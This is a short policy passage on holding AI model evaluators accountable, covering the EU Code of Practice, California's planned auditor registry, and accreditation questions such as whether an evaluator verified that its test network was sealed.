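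The EU Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to support valid conclusions about both the test itself and the world outside it. The AI Office can act against a developer that falls short, but not directly against the evaluator it hired. California's planned registry of AI auditors could eventually put pressure on evaluators themselves.

Accreditation bodies could start inspecting evaluators before there is agreement on how to measure catastrophic risk. They could begin with questions that have clear answers, such as whether the evaluator verified that its network was sealed, who signed off on the setup, and whom the evaluator must tell when something goes wrong. Irregular and its clients got into trouble over verifying that the network was sealed, and outsiders still can't establish who signed off on the setup.
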